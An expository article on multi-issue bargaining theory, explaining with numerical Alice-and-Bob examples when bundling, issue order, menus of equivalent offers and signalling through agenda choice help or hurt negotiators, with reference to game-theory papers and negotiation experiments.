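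The value left after Bob's wait has to be proportional to the gain because Bob is tempted to exaggerate his cost. The price in his eventual counter-offer splits the gain equally, so he can raise the price by 0.01 if he acts as though his cost were 0.02 higher. If the true gain is 0.5, his share is 0.25, and the extra 0.01 is 4 per cent of that share. To remove the temptation, the longer wait that goes with the higher cost has to destroy 4 per cent of the value. Overstating his cost by 0.02 also understates the gain by 4 per cent, so the value left has to shrink by the same percentage as the gain.

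This formula also applies to a bundle. Suppose Alice and Bob can also trade an easy item, on which both know the joint gain is 1. On the hard item, Alice aims her first offer at a Bob for whom the gain is 1, and she aims at the same Bob if she bundles. If they trade the items separately, they settle the easy one immediately. The table shows the joint gain left after any waiting.

| Joint gain on the hard item | Separate | Bundle |
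|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.605 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, Bob waits less when the items are bundled. Three quarters of the value is left when he makes his counter-offer, compared with half for the hard item alone, because delaying the easy item too makes his waiting more convincing. But the bundle is worth three times as much as the hard item, so the total loss is larger. This is the spread of trouble that Heifetz and Ponsatí describe. The last two rows illustrate their other point, about tying a good deal to a bad one. With a gain of −0.5 on the hard item, the parties eventually trade the bundle, even though Bob should have kept the hard item. With a gain of −1.5, they never trade.

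Alice and Bob share whatever is left equally in every row, so both would rather separate the items in every row but the first. Alice could shorten the wait for the bundle with a more generous first offer, but she would then pay more even if Bob would have settled for less. The exact figures also depend on which equilibrium Cramton chose from a continuum. In related models where the parties can't hold back an offer and the time between offers is very short, some equilibria have hardly any delay.

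The link between large gains and early agreement also holds outside that equilibrium. In *Bargaining Under Incomplete Information With the Help of Delay*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) list conditions that a bargaining rule should satisfy and find that only one rule satisfies them. Under this rule, the parties trade sooner when the surplus is higher. The rule doesn't depend on the parties' prior beliefs, whereas Cramton's bargainers need to know the distribution of each other's valuations.

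### Why the easy issue goes first

In Heifetz and Ponsatí's game, the bargainers set their own agenda. They can at any time make an offer, or signal that they are willing to talk, on one issue or on a bundle. Heifetz and Ponsatí show that the parties may well choose to negotiate issue by issue. Inderst found, by contrast, that when preferences are known, parties who choose their own agenda do best with the package.

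Alice and Bob don't have to know in advance which issue is easy. Suppose they bargain separately over two items with uncertain gains, and Bob waits on each as he does in Cramton's model. If the gains are 0.8 and 0.2, and Alice aims each offer at a Bob with a gain of 1, they trade the first item when 80 per cent of its value is left and the second when 20 per cent is left. The item with more to gain is settled first because Bob is in more of a hurry to trade it. They end up with 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they bundled the items and Alice aimed at a Bob with a total gain of 2, they would trade when half the value was left and end up with 0.5.

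Sometimes the parties do know which issue is likely to be hard to settle. *The Game of Negotiations* (Busch and Horstmann, 2002) studies this case. It calls an issue easy if the parties can settle it quickly, such as how to divide the pie in Rubinstein's game with full information. An issue is hard if it may involve long bargaining, either because some information is private or because the game has several equilibria. Busch and Horstmann find that the parties take easy issues first if each agreement takes effect as soon as they reach it.

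The second row of the table helps show why. If Alice and Bob trade the easy item first, they get its gain of 1 before the waiting starts, and they finish with 1.25. If they have to settle the hard item first, Bob's waiting delays the easy one too, as it does in a bundle, and they finish with 1.125.

They would also finish with 1.125 if they settled the easy item first but had to agree on the hard one before exchanging anything, so the order would then make no difference in this example. In Busch and Horstmann's model, the parties start with the large issue when no agreement takes effect until the end. Every party in that model prefers each agreement to take effect as soon as it is reached.

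### What the parties lose by separating

In these examples with items, Alice can pay Bob for whatever he gives up. She doesn't need to give way on another issue, so with separate talks she loses only the greater predictability of a bundle. Parties who can't pay each other can lose more from separate talks.

Suppose Alice and Bob run a shop together and neither will pay the other for a favour. Opening later in the evening would make Alice better off by 3 and Bob worse off by 1. Using a new supplier would make Bob better off by 3 and Alice worse off by 1. If they vote on each change separately, Bob blocks the later hours and Alice blocks the new supplier, but if they adopt both changes, each gains 2.

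The example now includes the two complications from earlier. Alice and Bob must also decide whether to repair the roof, which both know is worth 1 to each of them. Bob loses either 1 or 5 from the late opening, with equal chance, and only he knows which. If he would lose 5, he refuses to swap the late opening for the supplier. He still refuses if Alice adds the roof repair, because he would lose 1 overall.

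| What goes into one offer | Alice, on average | Bob, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Late opening and supplier together, roof separately | 2 | 2 |
| Each change separately | 1 | 1 |

They do best to bundle the two changes they can trade against each other and settle the roof separately. Settling everything separately is the worst choice here, even though it protects the deal on the roof, because it gives up a swap that is worth 2 to each of them half the time. If Bob were more likely than not to lose 5 from the late opening, settling everything separately would still give each of them 1, and the full bundle could give them less. With a 20 per cent chance that he would lose only 1, for instance, the full bundle would be worth 0.6 to each on average.

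Bundling may also help the parties find out which concessions are worth making. *Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining* analyses what happens when the party receiving the offer can first say which issue matters more to it. Its main finding is that such a statement can be credible if the issues are bundled, even when the parties want opposite things on every issue. The proposer then concedes more on the issue that matters more to the recipient, and agreement becomes more likely. If the parties bargain over the issues separately, the recipient lies about which one matters more.

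A statement of this kind would solve Alice's problem in the three-round example, where she lost from the package because she didn't know which pie Bob preferred. Suppose Bob tells her before she makes her offer. If he tells the truth, she offers him half of his favourite pie, worth 0.45 to him. If he lies, she offers him half of the other one, worth 0.05, and he has to refuse it and wait for his 0.45. He can't gain by lying, so she can believe him. She then keeps 1.5 instead of 1.1, which matches what she would get from separate talks. Bob still gets 0.45, compared with 0.25 from separate talks.

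## Offering several packages at once

Alice can also find out which pie Bob prefers without asking him, by offering a menu of packages instead of a single one. In the three-round example, each pie is worth 1 to her, and Bob values one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. She can let him choose between half of the first pie and half of the second.

First-pie Bob values these options at 0.45 and 0.05, and second-pie Bob values them at 0.05 and 0.45. Refusing is worth 0.45 to either of them, so each accepts the option he values at 0.45 and would refuse the other. Alice gets 1.5 either way, which is what she would get if she knew his weights.

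The same approach works with a fourth round, where Alice has to give Bob slightly more than half of his favourite pie.

| What Alice offers | Alice, 3 rounds | Bob, 3 rounds | Alice, 4 rounds | Bob, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One package | 1.10 | 0.45 | at most 1.07 | at least 0.46 |
| A choice of two packages | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| Each pie separately | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.38 |

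The menu also removes Bob's reason to mislead Alice. She expects the same payoff from a menu whatever his preferences are, so he gains nothing by changing her beliefs about them.

With three rounds, a menu protects Alice from doing worse than in separate talks, however many pies and types there are, as long as Bob knows her weights. In round two, every type of Bob has to leave her the same amount, so each picks his favourite from the same set of divisions. Alice can offer all of these choices as a menu in round one, with each share that Bob would have kept multiplied by the discount factor. In the example, he would keep the whole of his favourite pie in round two, so the menu gives him half of it. Each type picks his own division again, for the same reason as before, and the rest is worth as much to Alice as separate talks. So the claim that the package is never worse for either side, which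 fails here for a single package, holds if the proposer can offer a menu.

### What a menu cannot find out

A menu easily separates a Bob who wants the first pie from a Bob who wants the second, but separating two Bobs who want the same pie to different degrees is harder.

Suppose there are two rounds, δ is 1/2, and Alice values both pies at 1. Bob's weights are (3, 1) with probability 0.9 and (2, 1) with probability 0.1. If Alice knew his weights, she would offer him two thirds of the first pie if they were (3, 1) and three quarters of it if they were (2, 1). If she offers both options, Bob takes the three quarters whatever his weights, and she keeps 1.25.

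She can do better by making the second option less attractive to a (3, 1) Bob. If the choice is between two thirds of the first pie and half of each pie, a (2, 1) Bob takes the halves. A (3, 1) Bob values both options at 2, so he is willing to take the two thirds. Alice now gets 1.3 on average, slightly less than the 1.325 she would get if she knew his weights, because she has to give the two types of Bob a reason to choose different options.

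In *Bargaining with Mechanisms*, Pęski reaches a similar result for two players bargaining over one indivisible good and a payment, when only one player's preferences are private. Both players may propose any procedure for settling the matter. In the only equilibrium outcome, one of them proposes a menu that leaves the informed player, whatever their preferences, at least as well off as if those preferences were known. Among all such menus, this one is best for the uninformed player, and it needs no more than three options.

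*Alternating-offer bargaining over menus under incomplete information* (Inderst, 2003) studies a related model in which both sides can also propose menus. An agreement sets a payment and one other term, such as quantity or quality, and only one side has private information. For some parameter values, the two sides reach an efficient agreement in the first round in the only equilibrium.

Menus may not be enough when both sides have private preferences. If Alice offers two packages that she values equally, Bob learns how much of one pie she would give up for more of the other, and he may use that in his reply. Pęski (2024) explains that the analysis can focus on menus without losing anything when only one side has private preferences, but not when both do, partly because an offer may change what the other player believes.

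### When both sides know the total gain

Jackson and colleagues prove a general result for items with prices that allows private information on both sides. They assume that the parties know the total surplus, the largest joint gain from any combination of items, but not which combination produces it. If a proposer may put a price on every bundle, in every equilibrium the parties agree at once and realise the whole surplus, but if they have to negotiate each item separately, every equilibrium is inefficient. The inefficiency result requires real uncertainty about the items, since parties who knew each other's values could price each item separately without losing any surplus.

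The four rugs from the beginning show how the proposer sets the prices. Alice, who is selling, values two rugs at 0 and two at 8. Both sides know that the right deal produces a joint gain of 14. Alice decides how much of that gain to demand, say *D*, and prices every set of rugs *K* at her own value for the set plus *D*. If Bob values the set at *b*<sub>*K*</sub> and Alice values it at *a*<sub>*K*</sub>, he gains

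$$b_K-(a_K+D)=(b_K-a_K)-D$$

Alice gets *D* whichever set Bob buys. Bob gets the joint gain minus a constant, so his best choice is the set with the largest joint gain. Alice doesn't need to know which set that is.

If both have a discount factor of 1/2, *D* is 9.33. The right three rugs cost Bob 17.33 and are worth 22 to him, so he gains 4.67. If he bought only the two rugs that Alice values at 0, he would pay 9.33 for rugs worth 12 to him and gain 2.67. All four would cost 25.33, more than the 24 they are worth to him.

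The argument that no equilibrium wastes anything uses the same kind of offer. If the parties expected to end up with less than 14 between them, the proposer could demand a little more than its expected payoff and still leave the other side with more than it expected. Both know the total, so the proposer can be sure that the other side would accept. The proposer would therefore have a reason to depart from any wasteful equilibrium.

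The parties split the total surplus as they would split a single pie in Rubinstein's game without a deadline. The proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of it. When δ is 1/2, that is two thirds of 14, or 9.33. The result doesn't depend on how likely each combination of values is, so nobody has to design the menu around those probabilities.

Separate prices fail even in a simpler case from the 2016 draft by Jackson and colleagues. Alice has two rugs that are worth nothing to her. Bob values one at 2 and the other at 10, but Alice doesn't know which is which. Both know that she should sell him both rugs, for a total gain of 12.

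To sell both rugs immediately at separate prices, she can't ask more than 2 for either, so she earns at most 4. If she asks 3 for each, Bob buys only the rug he values at 10. She can earn more by asking a high price for each, selling Bob the rug he values more at once and agreeing on a price for the other a round later. Jackson and colleagues show that she can secure at least 10/(1 + δ) this way, which is more than 5 for any discount factor δ below 1. So she never sells both rugs in the first round, and the second one loses value while they wait. If she could price the pair, she would earn 12/(1 + δ), and they would trade both rugs at once.

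### Three items, with and without bundles

Bochet and colleagues use an example with three items, A, B and C, to show what the bundles and the knowledge each contribute. Suppose Alice is now the buyer and values each item at 0.5. Bob's costs are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, so Alice should buy A and C, for a total gain of 0.2. She knows only that each cost was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes one set of offers, and Bob can't make a counter-offer.

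If she can price only single items and doesn't know the total, she offers 0.25 for each, as she did in the earlier example with items worth 0.5 to her. Bob refuses all three offers.

If she can also price bundles, Bochet and colleagues have her offer 0.25 for one item, 0.67 for two and 1.12 for all three. Selling A and C would cost Bob 0.8, more than the 0.67 she offers for two items, so he refuses again. If each had cost him 0.3, he would still have refused 0.25 for either one alone, but he would have sold the pair for 0.67.

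Suppose next that both know the total gain is 0.2, but Alice can price only single items. Any item worth trading costs Bob between 0.3 and 0.5. To be sure of an efficient deal, Alice would have to offer 0.5 for each item, which would leave her with nothing. Bochet and colleagues conclude that she offers at least 0.3 and less than 0.5. With these numbers, her best price is 0.3, because there is a 70 per cent chance that one item accounts for the whole gain. In this case two items share the gain, so each costs Bob more than 0.3 and he refuses everything.

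With both the bundles and the knowledge, Alice offers 0.2 less than each bundle is worth to her, which is 0.3 for one item, 0.8 for two and 1.3 for all three. Bob would exactly cover his costs by selling A and C and lose money on any other bundle. He sells those two, perhaps for an extra penny, and Alice gets the whole gain.

| Total gain | What Alice may price | Her offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
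| Unknown | Single items | 0.25 each | No trade |
| Unknown | Any bundle | 0.25, 0.67 or 1.12 for one, two or three items | No trade |
| Known | Single items | 0.30 each | No trade |
| Known | Any bundle | 0.30, 0.80 or 1.30 for one, two or three items | Bob sells A and C |

Alice takes everything only because Bob can't make a counteroffer. If they took turns making offers, with a discount factor of 0.9, she would demand about 0.105 instead of 0.2 and offer 0.895 for the pair, leaving Bob with 0.095. They would still trade A and C immediately.

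The bundle prices for an unknown total come from treating each bundle as the only one on offer. When Alice offers several options, Bob compares them, and a high price for a pair can lead him to sell both items when selling just one would have been better for her. The two-item examples from earlier show how much she can gain by setting all the prices together. When each item is worth 1 to her, her best menu offers a third for either item and about 1.14 for both. When each is worth 0.5, it offers about 0.22 for either and 0.58 for both.

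| Value of each item to Alice | Separate offers | Bundle only | Best menu | Menu, if both knew the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.129 | 0.25 |

The figures are Alice's average payoffs. With a menu, she doesn't have to choose between bundling and separating, but when she doesn't know the total, she gets only slightly more than she would from the better of the two. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from her knowing how much to demand.

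### Knowing the total only roughly

Parties who don't know each other's values rarely know the exact total gain from a deal. Jackson and colleagues argue that they may know it approximately when the deal covers many items, because high and low gains on individual items average out.

Averaging works well only with many items. In the rug example, the gain on one rug is 0, 2, 2 or 10, each with probability 1/4. With four independent rugs, the expected total is 14 and the standard deviation is 7.7, more than half of the total. With 100 rugs, the expected total is 350 and the standard deviation is 38, still about a tenth of the total. Averaging also works badly if the same cause affects every item, for example if Bob might be rich and value all the rugs highly.

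Some negotiators can estimate the total gain in other ways. Bochet and colleagues suggest that negotiators may already have learned from earlier delay how much there is to gain, but not which issues belong in the deal.

In another case from Jackson and colleagues, two partners have to divide ten tasks equally. Alice ranks the tasks from 1 to 10 and lets Bob assign them, provided that hers have an average rank of 4. This works like a menu without money, since Bob can choose any assignment that meets her condition. If he wants her favourite task, he can give her those she ranks second to sixth. A random assignment would give her an average of 5.5, and the best possible one an average of 3. She can reasonably expect to get an average of 4, even though she doesn't know which tasks he likes.

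Jackson and colleagues also suggest that the theorem may help explain why strikes are rare. They cite figures showing that between 1948 and 2005, the United States never lost more than half a per cent of working days to strikes in any year. Unions and employers do bargain over many issues at once, from pensions to sick days. But strikes may also be rare because they are expensive for both sides, so we can't infer much from the figures about whether the parties know the total gain.

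Overestimating the total is worse than underestimating it. In the three-item example, the total is 0.2. If Alice demands 0.25, she offers 0.75 for the pair and Bob refuses. If she demands only 0.15, she offers 0.85 and they still make the right trade, but 0.05 of the gain goes to Bob.

She therefore has a reason to ask for less when she is unsure. If she thinks the total is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, her best demand is 0.15, which Bob always accepts. If the range is 0.05 to 0.25, her best demand is 0.125, which he refuses more than a third of the time. With this kind of menu, her uncertainty about the separate items matters only through the total, and moderate uncertainty about the total need not lead to a refusal.

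Once Bob can make counter-offers, even a tiny doubt about Alice's cost can cause a wasteful delay. Jackson and colleagues show this with a single item that Bob values at 10. Alice's cost is almost certainly 8, with a very small chance that it is 0. Prices are whole numbers, and the discount factor is 0.8. If everyone knew that her cost was 8, they would trade at once for 9. With the doubt, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice asks for 10, Bob refuses, and they trade for 9 a round later, which loses a fifth of the gain.

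Alice doesn't open with 9 because, in this equilibrium, Bob would take any opening price other than 10 as proof that her cost is 0, and would then refuse to pay more than 5. This belief is consistent with Bayes' rule because neither type of Alice opens with any other price in equilibrium.

Jackson and colleagues rule out such leaps by assuming that everyone makes every possible mistake with at least a small fixed probability. Suppose Bob is 99.9 per cent sure that her cost is 8, and there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she offers any given price by mistake. An unexpected price can then raise the probability that her cost is zero from 0.1 per cent to at most 10 per cent, so he remains at least 90 per cent sure that it is 8.

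With such mistakes and many independent items, an approximate version of the theorem still holds. The parties almost always agree in the first round and realise nearly the whole expected surplus. The loss per item shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of items, so making it ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as many items. In this version, a party first states how many items it values at each level and how much it demands, then fills in the details after the other side has agreed.

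A menu can sometimes lead to the efficient trade even when the total gain from trade is quite uncertain. In an example from Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues' lecture slides, *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (2018), a seller's costs for two items are 0 and 8, and the buyer's values are either (10, 2) or (2, 10). The largest possible total gain is 10 with the first type of buyer and 4 with the second. The seller offers the first item for 5 or both for 12. A (10, 2) buyer gains 5 by buying the first item alone. A (2, 10) buyer would lose on that deal but can break even by buying both. Each buyer picks the efficient trade, though this depends on there being so few possible values.

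### How many options a menu needs

A complete price list covers every combination of items. Three items form 7 combinations, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million.

The proposer can usually shorten the list. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a seller with four goods, who values the first two at 0 and the other two at 40. The buyer values two goods at 50 and two at 10, and each combination of seller and buyer values applies to exactly one good. The seller wants 35, half of the total gain of 70. She needs to offer only two packages, each priced at 75. One contains the first three goods, and the other contains the first two and the fourth. The buyer values one package at 110 and the other at 70, so he buys the one he values at 110.

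She can also state her value for each good and the gain she wants, and let the buyer put together any deal that gives her that gain. With twenty goods, this takes 21 numbers instead of a price for each of about a million packages. She has no reason to lie about the values if both know the total, because a false value may lead the buyer to choose a worse set of goods, and she can ask for a larger gain if she wants a larger share.

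This shortcut assumes that a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values. If a maintenance contract has value only with a licence, the seller has to state a separate value for the combination, and the list may again become very long.

### Experiments with equivalent offers

Negotiation researchers call such a menu multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs. The offers are equivalent because the person making them values them equally, as Alice does when she demands the same gain from every bundle. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing these menus with a single package as the opening offer.

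Negotiators who opened with a menu got better outcomes for themselves, and the joint outcome was also higher. Recipients thought these negotiators were trying more sincerely to reach an agreement, and the talks became more cooperative.

Monash Business School's *The art of the deal* (2019) describes one of the experiments, in which 82 MBA students negotiated in pairs as buyers and sellers of a television show. They had to agree on the licence fee, the number of times each episode could run and the financing terms, and could add a second show and a share of extra advertising revenue. Of the 41 pairs, 38 reached an agreement. Even if the pairs were divided equally between two conditions, each would have only about twenty, which is enough to reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. The case for menus therefore rests on the six experiments together.

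Only the person offering the menu gained. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, recipients of a menu made less aggressive counter-offers and ended up with slightly less than recipients of a single package. The joint outcome rose, so the offerer's gain was slightly larger than the joint increase. In the three-round example, the menu also helps only Alice, raising her payoff from 1.1 to 1.5 and leaving Bob's at 0.45.

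Offering two packages worked about as well as offering three, and Jun Gu, one of the researchers, warns that too many could overwhelm the recipient. A list of 1,023 prices would be useless to a person, regardless of the theorem's result.

Negotiators are often advised to offer menus as a way to learn the other side's priorities. Gu makes this argument too, but the experiments support this benefit less directly than the others. Leonardelli and colleagues attribute the higher joint outcome to a better chance that at least one opening package suits the recipient, which can happen without anyone learning anything. If Alice offers Bob half of one pie chosen at random, the offer is worth 0.25 to him on average, but if she lets him choose the pie, he can always take the half he values more, which is worth 0.45.

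The differences between the packages also affect what a choice reveals. In an example from the Harvard Program on Negotiation, a manager offers a job candidate three packages that the manager values equally. The candidate wants more days at home and a shorter contract.

| Package | Salary | Remote days per week | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| B | $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
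| C | $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

The candidate says he likes B best but that the salary is too low. The article infers that he cares more about salary and is flexible on the rest. But he turned down A, which pays $5,000 more, to get a shorter contract. If he valued each one-year reduction equally, he should like C even better, because giving up another $5,000 would shorten the contract by another year and give him an extra day at home. So he probably cares a good deal about avoiding a third year and much less about avoiding a second. The manager learns little from the remark about salary, since almost any candidate would make it.

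She would learn more from packages that differ in only two terms. His choice between $5,000 more and an extra remote day, with the same contract length, would show whether he values that day at more than $5,000.

The candidate may also choose strategically. When Bob picks half a pie in the three-round example, the game ends, and Alice can't use what she has learned against him. But in the experiments, talks continue after the menu, so if a recipient points to his favourite package, the other side may demand more in the next offer in return for what he likes about it.

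The person making the offers takes a similar risk. *The first-mover disadvantage* (2014), which reports two experiments on opening offers, finds that the first offer helped its sender when the two sides wanted opposite things on every issue. It hurt the sender when it revealed that both wanted the same outcome on some issue, because the recipient could exploit that information. If all three of the manager's packages had included an early start date, a candidate who also wanted to start early could have presented his agreement as a concession and asked for something in return.

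## What the choice of issues in an offer reveals

Suppose now that Bob makes the first offer and knows something about himself that Alice doesn't. If he can easily wait for a good deal, he would like her to know it, but she has no reason to believe him just because he says so.

He can instead make an offer that a weaker Bob wouldn't want to copy, which economists call signalling. Leaving an issue out of an offer can work as a signal, as waiting did in Cramton's model, because it postpones part of the deal.

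### Opening with a single pie

Bac and Raff (1996), in *Issue-by-Issue Negotiations: The Role of Information and Time Preference*, apply this idea to two players, here called Alice and Bob, who are dividing two pies. Bob is either patient or impatient, and only he knows which. In their signalling equilibrium, a patient Bob makes an offer on one pie and leaves the next offer to Alice, while an impatient Bob makes an offer on both.

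An example with the same structure, though not from their paper, shows why patient and impatient Bobs behave differently. Each pie is worth 1 to both players, there is no deadline, and the players collect their shares of a pie as soon as they agree on it. Alice's discount factor is 0.5. Bob's is 0.9 if he is patient and 0.5 if he is impatient.

If Alice knew Bob was patient, he could open by asking for 0.909 of each pie, or 1.818 in total, and she would accept. If she knew he was impatient, he could get only 0.667 of each, or 1.333 in total. A patient Bob can't prove his patience by asking for 1.818 in one package, because an impatient Bob would ask for it too. If Alice accepts, Bob gets his whole share immediately, so the package is worth the same to him whether he is patient or not.

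A patient Bob asks for 0.909 of the first pie only. Alice accepts, concludes that he is patient, and offers him 0.818 of the second pie in the next round. Discounted to the first round, that share is worth 0.736 to him, which brings his total to 1.645. An impatient Bob who copied him would value the second share at only 0.409 and end up with 1.318. He does slightly better by asking for a total of 1.333 in a joint offer on both pies.

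Let *b*<sub>H</sub> and *b*<sub>L</sub> be the shares of a pie that Bob can get with the first offer when Alice knows that he is patient or impatient, and let *d*<sub>H</sub> and *d*<sub>L</sub> be the two discount factors. This way of separating the types works if

$$b_H(1+d_Ld_H)\;\le\;2b_L\;\le\;b_H(1+d_H^2)$$

The left-hand inequality is the incentive constraint that stops an impatient Bob from copying a patient one. The right-hand inequality ensures that a patient Bob prefers signaling to making the impatient Bob's joint offer. In the example, the three numbers are 1.318, 1.333 and 1.645. If the impatient Bob's discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the middle number would rise to 1.667, and a patient Bob would no longer signal.

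### When waiting proves nothing

A patient Bob in this example could also prove his patience by letting the first round pass without a deal. If that convinced Alice, she would offer him 0.818 of both pies in round two, worth 1.473 to a patient Bob and 0.818 to an impatient one. The impatient Bob would still prefer his 1.333. But the patient Bob does better by settling one pie first, because he gets part of his payoff immediately.

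Busch and Horstmann (1997), in *A comment on issue-by-issue negotiations*, object that the discount factors Bac and Raff assume would lead to signalling even if every offer had to cover both issues. They also argue that both theorems in Bac and Raff's paper are wrong as stated, though they think the main one, on signalling, can be rescued. The first objection matters when interpreting real negotiations, because a bargainer may take issues one at a time simply to collect something early.

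Delay alone doesn't signal patience if an impatient Bob has much more to gain from seeming patient. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and everything else stays the same. An impatient Bob gets only 0.364 from the two pies if Alice knows he is impatient. He would get 0.474 if waiting a round convinced her he was patient, so he would wait just as a patient Bob would.

A patient Bob can still distinguish himself from an impatient one by adding a concession. He asks for only 0.127 of the first pie, although Alice would let him have 0.526 if she knew that he was patient. He then gets 0.474 of the second pie in the next round. This plan is worth 0.553 to him and 0.364 to an impatient Bob, who therefore gains nothing by copying it. The patient Bob gives up some of the first pie in return for a larger share of the second, which is worth more to him than to an impatient Bob.

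Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *Signaling via an agenda in multi-issue bargaining with incomplete information*, show that the choice of issues can allow signalling that would not otherwise occur. Patience is again private, but neither side collects anything until they have settled both issues. The informed types pool (make the same offer) in fewer cases than under a fixed agenda. Busch and Horstmann prove that there is a signalling equilibrium in which the strong type bargains issue by issue, but they don't rule out other equilibria.

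### Paying more for the first item

*The Game of Negotiations* has a stronger result for a buyer whose private information is how much he values an item rather than how patient he is. Suppose Alice is selling Bob two items that are worthless to her. Both players know that the first is worth 1 to Bob. The second is worth 1.2 to a keen Bob and 0.5 to a lukewarm Bob, and Alice thinks he is keen with probability 0.9. Both players have a discount factor of 0.9, and Bob makes the first offer.

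The lukewarm Bob is the stronger bargainer because he loses less if the deal falls through or comes late. If Alice knew Bob's type, a lukewarm Bob could buy both items for 0.711, while a keen Bob would have to pay 1.042. Bob can't prove he is lukewarm by waiting a round here, because a keen Bob would also wait if he could then pay the lukewarm Bob's price.

If every offer has to cover both items, both Bobs offer 0.938 and Alice accepts. If Bob may also offer on one item, the two Bobs no longer make the same offer. A lukewarm Bob could offer 0.6 for the first item alone and then, once Alice believed he was lukewarm, buy the second for 0.263, which would leave him with 0.613 instead of 0.562. A keen Bob would do worse this way, because he would have to wait for the second item, which is worth 1.2 to him. Busch and Horstmann assume that Alice reasons this way and concludes that an offer of 0.6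 for the first item comes from a lukewarm Bob.

Once Alice expects a lukewarm Bob to start with one item, however, a joint offer marks Bob as keen, and he has to pay the full 1.042. This makes a keen Bob more eager to pass as lukewarm, so the lukewarm Bob has to pay more for the first item to stop him. The price *p* that just removes the temptation solves

$$(1-p)+0.9\,(1.2-0.263)=2.2-1.042$$

which gives *p* = 0.685. If Alice already knew that Bob was lukewarm, he could open with 0.474 for that item. He therefore concedes about 0.21 on the first item to get a low price on the second.

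The table compares the payoffs under three sets of rules.

| Rules | Keen Bob | Lukewarm Bob | Alice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every offer covers both items | 1.262 | 0.562 | 0.938 |
| Bob may offer on one item, and each sale takes effect at once | 1.158 | 0.528 | 1.030 |
| Bob may offer on one item, but no sale takes effect until both are settled | 1.158 | 0.528 | 1.020 |

Both types of Bob would do better if they had to make joint offers. The freedom to signal helps Alice, because she learns which type she faces. With these numbers, a lukewarm Bob gains from that freedom only if Alice is at least 93 per cent sure that he is keen. Here the all-issue rule harms one side, Alice, as Lang and Rosenthal warned, but Bob would want to keep it.

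When each sale takes effect at once, the signalling equilibrium is the only one if Alice thinks Bob is keen with a probability above 0.73, given certain restrictions on what she may conclude from an unexpected offer. At somewhat lower probabilities there are several equilibria. If she already thinks Bob is probably lukewarm, he doesn't need to prove it, and they trade both items together. Alice doesn't open with a single item when she thinks Bob is probably keen, because a joint offer lets her separate the keen type from the lukewarm type, or satisfy both, at least as well, and she gets paid sooner.

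In Busch and Horstmann's model, a buyer who opens with a single item and pays generously for it is the tougher type. This conflicts with some of the advice in negotiation manuals. Busch and Horstmann cite writers who recommend starting with a hard issue to look tough, and others who warn that an early concession looks weak.

### Which item can carry the signal

The lukewarm Bob has to start with the item of known value if each sale takes effect at once. Suppose he started with the other item and paid enough to convince Alice that he was lukewarm. He would gain nothing from convincing her, because the only item left to buy would be one that both know is worth 1 to him, and her new belief wouldn't change its price.

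Heifetz and Ponsatí also find that easy issues go first, but for reasons that don't involve signalling.

If nothing changes hands until the end, Alice's belief matters whichever item they settle first, because Bob can't use the first item until they settle the second. But Bob can no longer prove anything by making a small concession. Suppose the lukewarm Bob pays 0.5 for the first item and convinces Alice. She will then ask 0.289 for the second, for a total of 0.789. If he had paid 0.6, she would have asked 0.189, for the same total. He recovers anything extra he pays for the first item through a lower price on the second, and so would a keen Bob who copied him.

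To make a concession that he can't recover, Bob has to pay more for the first item than he would normally pay for both. In this example, the first price has to be above 0.711, and it has to reach 0.848 to deter the keen Bob from making the same offer. Alice then asks only 0.065 for the second item. The lukewarm Bob couldn't start with the item he values at 0.5, because the price would be more than it is worth to him. If both items were worth more than 0.848 to him, he could start with either.

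This explains the earlier finding that large issues go first when agreements take effect only at the end. It relies on two restrictions. Prices can't be negative, because otherwise Bob could overpay for the first item and demand a rebate on the second. The parties also can't reopen an agreement, because otherwise he could take back the concession once it had served its purpose.

### Signalling with the contents of a package

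Bob can't signal with a joint offer in the last example because joint offers there can differ only in price, and both types of Bob want the lower price. He may be able to signal with a joint offer if he can also vary the quantity.

*Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015) models a buyer and a seller who take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the product is likely to be high or low. When he makes an offer, he may use both the quantity and the payment to signal which it is.

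In a numerical example, Alice makes the product for 30 a unit and Bob resells it for 60. Demand averages 80 units if it is high and 40 if it is low, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The joint profit is largest when Bob orders the average demand, and is then about 2,161 with high demand and 961 with low demand. Bob makes the first offer, but he is much less patient than Alice, with a discount factor of 0.4 against her 0.9. If Alice knew whether demand was high or low, Bob would keep only 15.6 per cent of the joint profit.

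A low-demand Bob would then order 40 units for 2,011 and make 150. But a high-demand Bob could place the same order and claim low demand. He would almost certainly sell all 40 units and make 389, compared with 338 from an honest order for 80. So Alice can't take an order for 40 units at that price as proof of low demand.

The low-demand Bob solves this by ordering slightly less, 38.3 units for 1,959. A high-demand Bob would make only 338 from that order, so he has no reason to copy it. He would have sold every unit, so he loses 60 for each one left out. A low-demand Bob would have sold the last unit only about half the time, so leaving it out loses him about 30 in expected sales, which is roughly what Alice saves by not making it. The low-demand Bob's profit therefore falls only from 150 to just under 147.

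This signal takes effect immediately and costs very little, whereas signaling by splitting the issues requires a wait. Sometimes the buyer doesn't need to distort the order. For example, if both discount factors are 0.9, a high-demand Bob makes 1,137 from an honest order and 745 from the low-demand order, so both types can order the efficient quantity.

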